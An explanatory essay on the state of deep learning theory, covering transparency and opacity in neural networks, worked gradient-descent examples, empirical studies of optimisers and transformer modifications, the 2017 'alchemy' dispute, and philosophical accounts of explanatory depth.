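# How well deep learning is theoretically understood, and how to judge the depth of a young field's theory

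## What would it mean to understand a learning method?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer adjusts a large formula, called a neural network, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Practitioners do not write out rules for the task, such as recognising cats in photographs. Language models, image recognition and the prediction of protein structures all use this technique. The engineers who build such systems can print every number inside them and still call them black boxes without contradiction, because the word "understand" covers several different achievements.

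### The ingredients

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep learning system into four parts. The architecture is a formula, a chain of simple operations arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. The data are the examples, usually pairs of an input and a desired output, such as a photograph and the label "cat". The loss is a function that summarizes the network's mistakes on those examples in one number, where lower is better. The learning rule is the procedure for changing the weights to reduce the loss. The architecture, loss and learning rule together make up a learning method, which takes in data and produces a predictor.

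The basic learning rule is gradient descent, and it fits on one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the list of all the weights, t counts the steps and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Subtracting the gradient therefore changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η scales these changes. Researchers choose it before training starts, along with the number of layers and their width, and call such settings hyperparameters. The starting weights θ(0) are usually random numbers. In practice, engineers compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples at a time, and often use more elaborate versions of the rule.

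The goal of learning is to perform well on new data. A program could get a perfect score on its training examples by storing them, so researchers hold some data back to test it. Training error is the error on the examples used for learning, and test error is the error on the held-back examples. A network generalises when it performs well on new data from the same source as its training data. It overfits when it fits the accidents of its training data, including noise, and does worse on new data as a result.

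Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that researchers typically judge generalisation by the gap between a model's performance on training data and on test data, both drawn at random from the same pool. This is a modest standard. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but it would have disappeared if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat.

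### Three things to know about a line

There are at least three things to understand about a learning method. The first is the training procedure, which means knowing why the learning rule produces the network it does and what it would have produced with other data or another learning rate. The second is the function the trained network computes, or which output it gives for each input. The third is the mechanism, the internal steps by which the network gets from input to output. Small examples show that it is possible to understand one of these without understanding another.

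Take three data points, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), and the architecture y = wx, which has a single weight. For the loss, take half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)² + (3w − 5)²]

The slope of this loss is 14w − 23, where 14 is 1² + 2² + 3² and 23 is 1·2 + 2·3 + 3·5. It is zero only at w = 23/14, about 1.64, so this simplest form of linear regression has exactly one best line.

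The course of training is just as easy to work out. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between w and 23/14 by 1 − 14η. With η = 0.05 that factor is 0.3, and a run that starts at w = 0 goes to 1.15, then 1.495, then about 1.60. With any η above 1/7 the factor is below −1, so w swings back and forth across 23/14 and gets farther from it at each step. If the last y had been 6 instead of 5, 23 would become 26, and the fitted w would be higher by 3/14, about 0.21. We can work all this out without running anything. The function is a straight line through the origin, and the mechanism is one multiplication, so both are easy to see too.

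Nearest neighbours, a different method, stores the training examples and predicts the output for a new input by finding the closest stored example and copying its output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives this kind of method as an example of a clear procedure. With the three points above, the resulting function is also simple: 2 for inputs below 1.5, 3 from there to 2.5, and 5 beyond. But with a million photographs, the function divides a space with thousands of dimensions into a million cells, and in general it has no description much shorter than the photographs themselves. Someone could therefore understand the rule fully without knowing what the function looks like.

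### The same three points, with a network

We can also fit a two-layer network to the same points. Each unit in its hidden layer is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, bx + c). This function is zero on one side of a bend and a sloped line on the other. The network's output is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight a.

We can work out several facts about this network before training it. Its output must be a chain of straight pieces with at most one bend per hidden unit. Large ReLU networks have a similar structure, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes as linear patches stitched into one continuous surface. Two hidden units are enough to fit all three points exactly. If every hidden unit initially outputs zero on all three inputs, the gradient is zero and the weights never change.

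What does not follow is which function comes out. Here are three networks with two hidden units each:

- A: max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 2)
- B: max(0, x + 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2.5)
- C: max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 2 − x)

| Input x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 0 | 1.64 | 3.29 | 4.11 | 4.93 | 6.57 |
| Network A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Network B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 8 |
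| Network C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Unlike the line, all three networks have zero training error. Their predictions differ at inputs outside the training data, and the three points don't determine which network is right. If a fourth point were found at (4, 6.5), the line would predict it more accurately than any of the networks, and network B would look badly overfitted.

So there is no counterpart here to "w = 23/14", because which of these functions gradient descent reaches, if any, depends on the starting weights and the learning rate as well as the data. There is also no counterpart to "w goes up by 3/14". If the last y is again 6 and training gets back to zero error, the output at x = 3 must rise by exactly 1, but the data don't determine what happens at 2.5 or 4. Even the weights lack the plain meaning that w had, because doubling b and c in one unit and halving its outgoing weight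 a doesn't change any output. Given the starting weights, the program is deterministic, so anyone can find the answer by running it. There is generally no known way to get the answer without running it, though mathematicians can do so for certain idealised networks, including very wide ones.

Networks A and C give identical outputs for every input from 0.5 upwards, yet they work differently. Network A starts with a gentle slope and adds steepness above x = 2, while Network C starts with a steep slope and adds a correction below x = 2. A mechanism account, which covers the internal steps, distinguishes the two networks on that range, whereas an input-output account, which covers what a network will output or how often it will be right, does not. The internal difference matters because at x = 0 one network gives 1 and the other gives 2, and testing both only on inputs above 0.5 would not have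 revealed this.

A network with two hidden units is small enough that anyone can write down an account of its mechanism. When a network has billions of weights, we can still print them all, but almost nobody can learn anything from reading them. Researchers have, however, identified some of the working parts, which they call circuits.

### Kinds of transparency

Philosophers and computer scientists have drawn these lines in several ways, and the vocabularies overlap without matching.

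Lipton divides transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the weights and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that there was no such guarantee for deep networks.

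According to Lipton's paper, simple models can do surprisingly badly on the first two counts. A linear model with enough inputs is no more simulatable than a compact neural network, and arguably less so. Its weights can also be misleading. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Linear models are clearly better only on algorithmic transparency.

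Some later work uses Lipton's third term in a different sense. Lipton was writing about training, but *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* uses the term for the procedure that leads from an input to an output, which is a property of the trained model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which credits the scheme partly to Lipton, does the same. A neural network does rather well in the newer sense, because the path from input to output is open to inspection, but badly in the original one.

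*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency in scientific software in general. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Each can be missing while the others are present. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey knew the algorithm they were using, but when they ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages, they found coding errors that their community had not known about. The code was not doing quite what they thought. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware and cause failures that reading the code would not reveal.

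Creel also finds Lipton's simulatability too weak. Following one input to its output shows only how the program handled that input, and a program may have one path that is easy to follow and a thousand that are too hard to follow. Given a neural network's weights and an image, a person can trace every neuron's response through to the final classification, at least in smaller networks. It remains unclear why the network got the image right and how much each neuron contributed. Creel classes this as a lack of functional transparency, and adds that a machine learning system has two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that training produces. People can understand the learning algorithm thoroughly and still know almost nothing about the one it produces.

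In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge further divided opacity into two "dimensions", which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises as opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. The second also concerns the data. For example, a network that sorts particle collisions from raw detector readings may have come to rely on a quantity physicists would recognise, such as the mass of a particle that has already decayed. Studying gradient descent will not reveal which quantity it is. Anders Søgaard made a similar division in 2023, between why a network gives a particular output for a given input and why its weights took the values they did given the training data.

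Scientists who use networks often want to understand the phenomenon their data describe rather than the network itself, and for that purpose opacity may matter less. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports Emily Sullivan's view that scientific understanding is limited by uncertainty about the link between the model and the phenomenon, not by opacity as such. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) draws on Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz to distinguish two kinds of understanding. Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the items in a domain are connected, and probabilistic connections are enough. Explanatory understanding, on the stricter readings, requires knowing how a phenomenon actually comes about. Applied to learning methods, this distinction suggests that a good account of how inputs relate to outputs is already a kind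 of understanding, even if it explains nothing about the internal workings.

### Is anything hidden?

Simon and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity, not opacity. Researchers in many sciences have to infer the governing equations from observation, but deep learning researchers wrote the equations themselves and can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. The subject is hard, they argue, because millions or billions of weights interact in nonlinear ways that depend on hyperparameters and on data that nobody has managed to characterise simply.

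Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, agree about the access but reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how the weights evolve during training, and they trace it to three features of training. First, the result depends on how engineers draw the starting weights. In one experiment they cite, this choice changed test error by up to 12%, and in another it determined whether the network converged at all. Second, each weight's update depends on all the other weights, and changes them in turn through the gradient. Third, the result depends on the data in ways no one can predict. In one study, altering a single training image imperceptibly flipped the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl argue that the method would not learn as it does without these features,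 so some of the opacity may be irreducible.

The evidence on starting weights is weaker than it looks. The experiments compared different recipes for drawing them, and Stein and Raidl concede that it is debatable whether a change of recipe counts as a small change. A larger problem is that sensitivity does not imply irreducible opacity, as one of their own illustrations shows. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. Individual paths are practically impossible to predict even though the rule is fully known. Yet mathematicians know exactly how the values are distributed in the long run. From almost any starting point, about 20% of them fall below 0.1.

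Simon and colleagues hope for a similar theory of neural networks, one that describes coarse averages rather than individual weights. Whether such a theory can work for networks is an empirical question that a one-line map can't settle. But sensitivity alone doesn't rule it out, and Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that finding the right coarse description might be promising.

Nguyen (2026) raises a different objection in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, while also granting that networks are fully specified. Nguyen points out that chemists can study large collections of molecules, which are complex too, because molecules have formulae and electrons have mass and spin. The features of a network, the intermediate quantities it computes, have no such descriptions, and it is often unclear whether to look for the cause of a behaviour in single neurons, in the interaction of layers,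 in the optimisation or in the data. There may be no short description of the computation that a person could follow. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses a related idea, which Paul Humphreys calls "representational opacity". Scientists can say why they built a feature by hand, but when training builds the feature, it is difficult for them to trace how it arose or to tell whether it reflects anything that matters in their discipline.

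Nguyen's objection seriously weakens the hope of a mechanism account, but it matters much less for a theory of training, which need not say what any feature stands for. The slogan about complexity also needs two qualifications. First, outsiders often have no access to the weights or the data. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* cites a 2016 analysis by Jenna Burrell that counts corporate and state secrecy among the sources of opacity. Second, even the engineers don't know the full distribution behind the data. Simon and colleagues list the data as samples from an unknown distribution, and generalisation depends on how well the network does on the rest of it. Nobody could tell from the three points on the page whether the output at x = 4 should be 6.5 or 8, even with full access to the network.

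### Physics, biology, psychology

If a complete printout doesn't amount to understanding, researchers have to decide what to look for in it. Simon and colleagues describe three levels of study. At the level of physics, researchers look for quantitative laws of the training process and its averages. Simon and colleagues call the theory they hope for at this level learning mechanics, after mechanics in physics. At the level of biology, researchers take trained networks apart to find the features and circuits inside, a field known as mechanistic interpretability. At the level of psychology, they study a model's abilities, personality and goals.

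The paper compares these to the levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any system that processes information: its physical implementation, its algorithm, and what it computes. The comparison is loose, since Marr's levels describe a finished system and learning mechanics is mostly about how a network forms during training.

The kind of statement we can expect differs between levels. Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative. They think this is natural because meaningful categories are hard to describe mathematically, and they invite doubters to write down a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values. A theory of training would be quantitative from the start but too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

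Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give a practical reason to care about the middle level. They write about what models understand rather than what people understand about models, but the two are connected when a doctor has to decide whether to trust a language model's diagnosis. They argue that a complete mathematical specification of the calculation would not help her, because it is equally consistent with a sound procedure and a fragile shortcut. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark would not help either, because a model could reach it with a good deal of guessing from surface cues. She needs to know which procedure produced this diagnosis, and there may be no single answer. On the evidence they review, language models often run several mechanisms of uneven quality in parallel on one task, and more than one combination of these mechanisms can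 be enough to produce the output.

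## How does heuristic practice differ from a method with predictable results?

For some learning methods, a short calculation can replace the experiment. When the line y = wx was fitted to three points, the loss had a curvature of 14, and that number alone determined which learning rates would work. Engineers who train neural networks rarely have such a number. They rely on heuristics, which are practices they keep because they have worked before, even though no derivation shows when they will work.

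### A learning rate worked out in advance

Take the loss L(w) = ½λw², a bowl with its lowest point at w = 0. The number λ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as w changes. The slope at w is λw, so a step of gradient descent replaces w with

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Every step multiplies w by the same factor. The run converges only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive learning rate means η < 2/λ. For the fitted line, which has a curvature of 14, the threshold is 1/7.

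Real losses have many directions with different curvatures, and two are enough to show the difficulty. For L(u, v) = ½(10u² + v²), gradient descent multiplies u by 1 − 10η and v by 1 − η at each step:

| Learning rate η | Factor for u | Factor for v | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | u reaches 0 in one step; v takes 44 steps to fall to 1% of its start |
| 2/11, about 0.18 | −0.82 | 0.82 | both fall to 1% in 23 steps |
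| 0.21 | −1.1 | 0.79 | v falls to 1% in 20 steps; after 44 steps u is 66 times its start |

The steep direction limits the learning rate, and the flat direction then determines how long training takes. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 10, is called the condition number. If it were 1,000, training would take about 2,300 steps to bring both weights down to 1%, even at the best learning rate.

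The calculation also reveals a failure that a trial run can miss. When training starts at u = 0.01 and v = 1 with η = 0.21, the loss falls from 0.50 to below 0.01 in ten steps, but by step 44 it has risen to 2.2. Anyone who stopped the run after ten steps would think the learning rate was excellent.

### What makes a problem predictable

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in their standard textbook *Convex Optimization*, describe least squares as a mature technology. The method minimises a sum of squared errors, and for a linear model a formula gives the answer, w = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb, where A holds the inputs and b the desired outputs. For the three points, AᵀA is 14 and Aᵀb is 23, so w is again 23/14. The running time is also predictable, growing in proportion to n²k for n weights and k examples. The user doesn't need to choose a starting guess or a learning rate.

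Boyd and Vandenberghe describe nonlinear optimisation in general as partly an art. The user tries different starting points, algorithms and settings, and gets a solution that is better than nearby ones but may be far from the best.

In a talk, Boyd (2004) quoted the mathematician R. Rockafellar, who put the "great watershed" in optimization between convex and nonconvex problems, rather than between linear and nonlinear ones. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of such a function is also its lowest value, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill can't get stuck above it. Engineers trust convex solvers enough to run them during Falcon 9 rocket landings, where they finish in milliseconds.

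A network's loss is generally not convex, as an example with two hidden units shows. Network A from the earlier example, max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 2), fits the three points exactly. Swapping its two hidden units leaves the outputs the same, so the swapped weights also have zero loss. Halfway between these two settings, both units compute max(0, x − 0.5), and the network outputs 1, 3 and 5 where it should output 2, 3 and 5. The loss there is ½, but a convex loss could not rise between two points where it is zero.

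The curvature also changes as the weights move, so there is no single λ to put into 2/λ. Gradient descent often still trains networks well, even near the stability threshold, but engineers can't calculate the right learning rate from the problem before training.

### Recipes and tuning

Engineers have a recipe. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained their language models with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients and also shrinks every weight slightly. They set the peak learning rate to 0.0003, two averaging constants to 0.9 and 0.95, the shrinkage (weight decay) to 0.1 and the cap on the gradient's length to 1.0. The learning rate rose from zero over 2,000 steps, then fell gradually to a tenth of its peak. These values are conventional and are not calculated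 from an equation.

When conventional hyperparameters aren't good enough, engineers tune them. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tried a grid of values for one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. In one example, a longer warm-up lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. They repeated the process until no single change helped, but a different combination of changes might still do better.

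Researchers find out which parts of a design matter by ablation, which means removing or replacing one part and training again. A well-known example involves the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models. It alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A standard feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried replacing the first half of this layer with a product of two projections of the input, so that one acts as an adjustable gate on the other. This needs a third matrix, so Shazeer cut the hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights and the computation the same.

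The measure was log-perplexity on held-out text, which is lower when the model gives the correct words a higher probability. The standard layer scored 1.677. Two gated versions, SwiGLU and GEGLU, scored 1.636 and 1.633, or about 4% more probability on each correct piece of text. Short repeated runs of the standard layer varied by about 0.005, so the gain was much larger than the noise. Among Shazeer's other variants, smoother activation functions without a gate did not improve the score (1.679 and 1.683), while a gate with no activation function scored 1.648. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the gate's multiplication.

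Why it does is another matter. "We attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence," Shazeer wrote in the conclusion.

A partial explanation came six years later. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move and training behaves like the quadratic example, with one direction for each eigenvalue of a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. They proved that, for random Gaussian inputs, the condition number scales as n/d without a gate and n/d² with one, where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs. A smaller condition number means faster training. In their experiments on image and language models, gating also made little difference to the gap between training and test loss, which fits the idea that its benefit is speed.

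This explains a result that was already known, and the fit is loose. For d = 768, the width of Shazeer's model, the two scalings differ by a factor of 768, and no effect in Shazeer's results is close to that large. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the condition number governs only the slowest direction, but it means the theorem explains the sign of the effect and not its size. The theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, which text is not, and covers only small networks whose features stay fixed.

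### Do the gains carry over?

Shazeer's gate was one of many proposed improvements. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase and compared each with a transformer of 223 million weights. They kept the hyperparameters fixed and held either the number of weights or the computation roughly constant. They trained each model for 524,288 steps, then tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, with separate runs on translation.

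Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small, like a new activation function, or made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. Gated layers did well again, with SwiGLU cutting the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Shazeer had used the same codebase and co-authored the comparison, which makes this result weaker confirmation. The wide use of gated layers in open language models since then is better evidence.

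To check whether bad implementations had caused the failures, Narang and colleagues wrote to the creators of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. Untuned settings are a more serious concern, so the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on its original loss of 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, still worse than the standard transformer's 2.182. Narang and colleagues also argued that a useful change should work without much retuning.

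That last argument is too quick, because the fixed hyperparameters suited the standard model. Wen and colleagues later showed that shared settings can make comparisons unfair, at least between optimisers, the rules for updating the weights. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, although the two optimisers are conceptually similar. Some of the changes that failed in 2021 might therefore have succeeded with their own settings. The failures are still useful to an engineer who wants to add a new part to an existing recipe.

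Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. They tested 19 modifications (20 in the paper's count, which includes the unmodified baseline) on models with 1.2 billion weights, scoring each by its average over 12 language benchmarks. Three baseline runs with different random seeds averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. After a correction for the 19 comparisons, two remained: Softpick, which changes the attention calculation and gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation steps and gained 0.7. At 3 billion weights, all three HybridNorm runs broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500.

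Three seeds are very few for estimating noise. In a direct comparison of three runs each, Softpick's advantage had a p-value of 0.0053, which would not meet the corrected threshold of 0.0026. The evidence for the large failures is much stronger, and one of them shows that a quick measurement such as validation loss can mislead. Replacing the usual attention weights with sigmoid functions raised that loss by only 2.4% but lowered benchmark scores by 16 points.

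Optimisers have a similar record. Papers had claimed that new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, and tuned each separately. They measured speed in data, so a speedup of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 1.4 times as much text to reach the same loss. Much of the claimed advantage came from a poor baseline. Several of the earlier papers had trained AdamW with the recipe published for GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-weight model.

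No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The fastest, such as Muon and Soap, multiply the gradient by matrices instead of rescaling each weight's gradient separately. Their speed advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights, where it no longer showed up in benchmark scores (Muon averaged 66.98 and AdamW 67.15). Wen and colleagues also found that loss curves could cross several times late in training, so a comparison made halfway might be misleading about which optimiser is better, much as the first ten steps were in the quadratic example.

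Even this careful study doesn't settle the ranking. A concurrent comparison by Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimisers AdEMAMix and Mars ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains most of the disagreement. The most thoroughly tuned runs by Semenov's team used at most 0.1 million tokens (pieces of text) per step, while Wen's team used at least 0.4 million, probably because the two teams had different hardware. If so, which optimiser comes out best depends partly on how many chips a laboratory has.

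### The alchemy dispute

The dispute over this way of working became public in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting an award that he and Benjamin Recht had won at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, for an older paper on a simpler kind of model. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a theorist, explains the charge as a complaint about the growing number of tricks that work well but are poorly understood. The post also says that alchemists apparently made useful discoveries, and compares alchemy to cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon and of Diffie and Hellman.

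In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before the theory of flight, because theorists don't take up a messy phenomenon until it matters in practice. He compared using only methods that have a theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. He also thought this attitude dangerous, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, for lack of a guarantee that they would converge.

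In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention", and did not ask anyone to give up on neural networks. By rigour they mainly meant better experiments, like the controlled experiments physicists run, and they cared less about adding theorems. They also corrected one of their examples of unstable training, which had turned out to be a software bug. A rounding change had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero. In their two other examples, which still held, changing the order in which a computer added up numbers could send gradient descent to a dramatically different solution.

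LeCun's list of inventions that preceded their theory is a good reply to anyone who wants theory first, but it doesn't answer a request for better experiments. It also can't show that a theory of deep learning will arrive, since it leaves out any inventions that never acquired one. LeCun did say that the field needs better understanding, and *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing* recounts a later talk that presented deep learning as an engineering science, the study of new artefacts. When the alchemy label became popular again, a researcher named Gilbert told VentureBeat that LeCun's generation had fought to make these methods scientifically defensible, while much of the money and energy now came from people with other motives.

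By 2026 there was little disagreement that deep learning was largely a heuristic practice. Even Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, concede that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They too cite the steam engine and the aeroplane, but their argument for a coming theory rests on results they think already point to one. Medicine and neuroscience also work with incomplete theories, yet nobody calls them alchemical. Nguyen's explanation is that a neural network's behaviour is hard to trace to any one level of the system, and its learned features are hard to interpret. Nguyen also thinks AI is distinctive in using testing and monitoring in place of understanding. Aeronautical engineers test designs whose limits theory has already set, whereas AI developers often have to find the limits by testing.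 They also have less reason to look for explanations, because adding data and computation keeps improving performance.

A further difference is me­dicine's strong tradition of controlled trials.

Deep learning has fewer of them, but Narang, Wen, Zhao and their colleagues come close to what Rahimi and Recht asked for by holding most things fixed in their comparisons, measuring the noise and reporting the failures.

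### Four grades of practice

"It works" can mean several things, and it helps to separate them.

| Grade | What practitioners know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trick | It has helped in some setting | HybridNorm, which helped at 1.2 billion weights and broke down at 3 billion |
| Rule of thumb | It usually helps, with exceptions that nobody has fully mapped | Setting weight decay to 0.1 |
| Reliable empirical regularity | It holds to a measured accuracy over a tested range | The formula that Wen and colleagues fitted for choosing hyperparameters |
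| Derived guarantee | It follows from stated assumptions | η < 2/λ on a quadratic loss |

A practice can move between grades as evidence comes in. In 2017 Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues found in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that optimisers which adapt the step for each weight often did worse on new data than plain gradient descent on small batches, and they suggested that practitioners reconsider using them. AdamW, an optimiser of this kind, later became the standard for language models. The 2017 experiments may have been sound, but the advice did not extend to every later use.

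Using gated layers is probably still a rule of thumb. Zhao and colleagues used SwiGLU, a gated layer, in their baseline. An ungated layer that squares the output of the usual ReLU scored half a point higher with the same number of weights. The difference was not statistically significant after their correction, but the result gives no evidence that a gate is necessary.

The formula from Wen and colleagues has a better claim to reliability. For each sensitive hyperparameter h they fitted

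h(N, D) = αN^(−A)D^(−B) + β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and α, β, A and B are constants chosen to match 12 smaller settings. At 1.2 billion weights, the formula's choices for AdamW gave a loss within 0.003 of the best that a full search could find. Scaling laws, which relate the loss itself to size and data, are better-known regularities of this kind.

Yet someone could use the formula every day without knowing why the best learning rate depends on size as it does, or at what size the pattern will end. A new architecture would require a new fit. A method's long run of successes can also come partly from people keeping the designs that work with it. Rahimi and Recht pointed out that practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent can train them, so the architectures they keep train well with gradient descent and often do badly with faster algorithms.

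Guarantees have the opposite weakness, in that their reasoning is clear but their assumptions may be false. For example, the loss ¼w⁴ is not quadratic, and its curvature at w is 3w². At w = 1 the curvature is 3, so the quadratic rule would allow any learning rate below 2/3. A learning rate of 0.5 does work from there, taking w to 0.5, then to about 0.44, and slowly on towards zero. From w = 3, the same learning rate sends w to −10.5 and then to about 568. The theorem behind the quadratic rule is correct, but an engineer who measured the curvature at 1 and trusted the rule everywhere would wrongly expect 0.5 to work from w = 3 too.

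A guarantee can also hold but be of little use, which was part of LeCun's complaint about the years when researchers preferred convex methods. Least squares always finds the line with the smallest squared error on the training points, but that line will predict badly if the points lie on a circle.

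## How can the depth of a theory be judged?

Philosophers of science have proposed ways to measure a theory's depth, mostly with physics in mind. These measures are better than proof or accuracy, neither of which shows how deep a theory is. They all have well-known weaknesses, but the weaknesses differ, so there is good reason to use several measures at once.

### Depth as a range of what-ifs

Galileo's law is that an object dropped near the ground falls about 4.9t² metres in t seconds, so it falls 44 metres in three seconds. This works for any modest height on Earth, but on Mars the object would fall only about 17 metres in that time. Newton's laws give the distance as ½(GM/R²)t², where M and R are the planet's mass and radius and G is a constant of nature. That formula covers Mars too, and also an Earth with twice the mass and the same radius, where the object would fall 88 metres.

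The philosophers Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use this pair of laws to define depth. In their view, an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, so that we can work out what would have happened if things had been different. An intervention is an idealised experiment that changes one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. A relationship explains an outcome only if it holds under at least some interventions that would alter the outcome. Among relationships that meet this condition, one is deeper than another if it holds under a wider range of changes.

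A relationship can be shallow and still explain something. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of an equation that relates a plant's height to the amounts of water and fertiliser it gets. The equation may be right for ordinary amounts, but it fails if the gardener gives the plant the whole season's water on the last day. A theory of the plant's physiology would cover that case too. The formula that Wen and colleagues fitted for choosing hyperparameters is shallow in the same way as the equation.

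Hitchcock and Woodward distinguish this range from scope, the number of different things a law applies to. Joining Galileo's law to a law about gases with the word "and" produces a statement that applies to more things than either law, but it doesn't better explain why an object took three seconds to fall. The distinction matters for deep learning because researchers often find the same pattern in many networks. A pattern could appear in every large language model and still vanish if the training data changed.

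Neural networks make the problem with measuring depth only by what-if questions especially clear. Running the training program gives the right answer to every question about a different learning rate, so by this standard the program would be the deepest theory of deep learning. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues more generally that the 2003 account can't show why a high-level explanation is ever better than a more detailed one. In *Explanatory Depth*, the philosopher Brad Weslake defends a rival account on which sciences such as biology can explain more deeply than fundamental physics. Imbert (2013) adds that making an explanation deeper in Woodward's sense can mean adding irrelevant facts to it, but still counts control over a system as a virtue in an explanation, though not an essential one.

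Hitchcock and Woodward could reply that a good explanation makes the dependence explicit, and that a program doesn't. That requirement seems to belong in any test of depth, but it concerns whether an explanation is short enough to grasp, which is different from its range.

### Explaining more with less

In 1974 Michael Friedman argued that science gives understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. For example, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules accounts for the pressure of a gas, the speed at which it diffuses and the heat it absorbs, which had been separate facts before. Philip Kitcher developed the idea by looking at arguments instead of facts. For Kitcher, a theory unifies when scientists can use the same few patterns of argument to derive many different results.

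Judging depth by unification deals with the training program, which has to be run again for every question and never reduces two facts to one. But Hitchcock and Woodward find a dilemma in Kitcher's version. Kitcher rejects the claim that Jones, a man, failed to get pregnant because he took birth control pills, since an account based on Jones's sex fits into a more unified set of explanations. If being less unified is enough to disqualify an explanation, then Galileo's law stopped explaining anything once Newton's more unified theory appeared. If it isn't enough, then the pills do explain why Jones isn't pregnant, though only shallowly.

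A theory can also unify many results and still be too flexible. A theory that could fit any result would unify all of them, but we would learn nothing from it.

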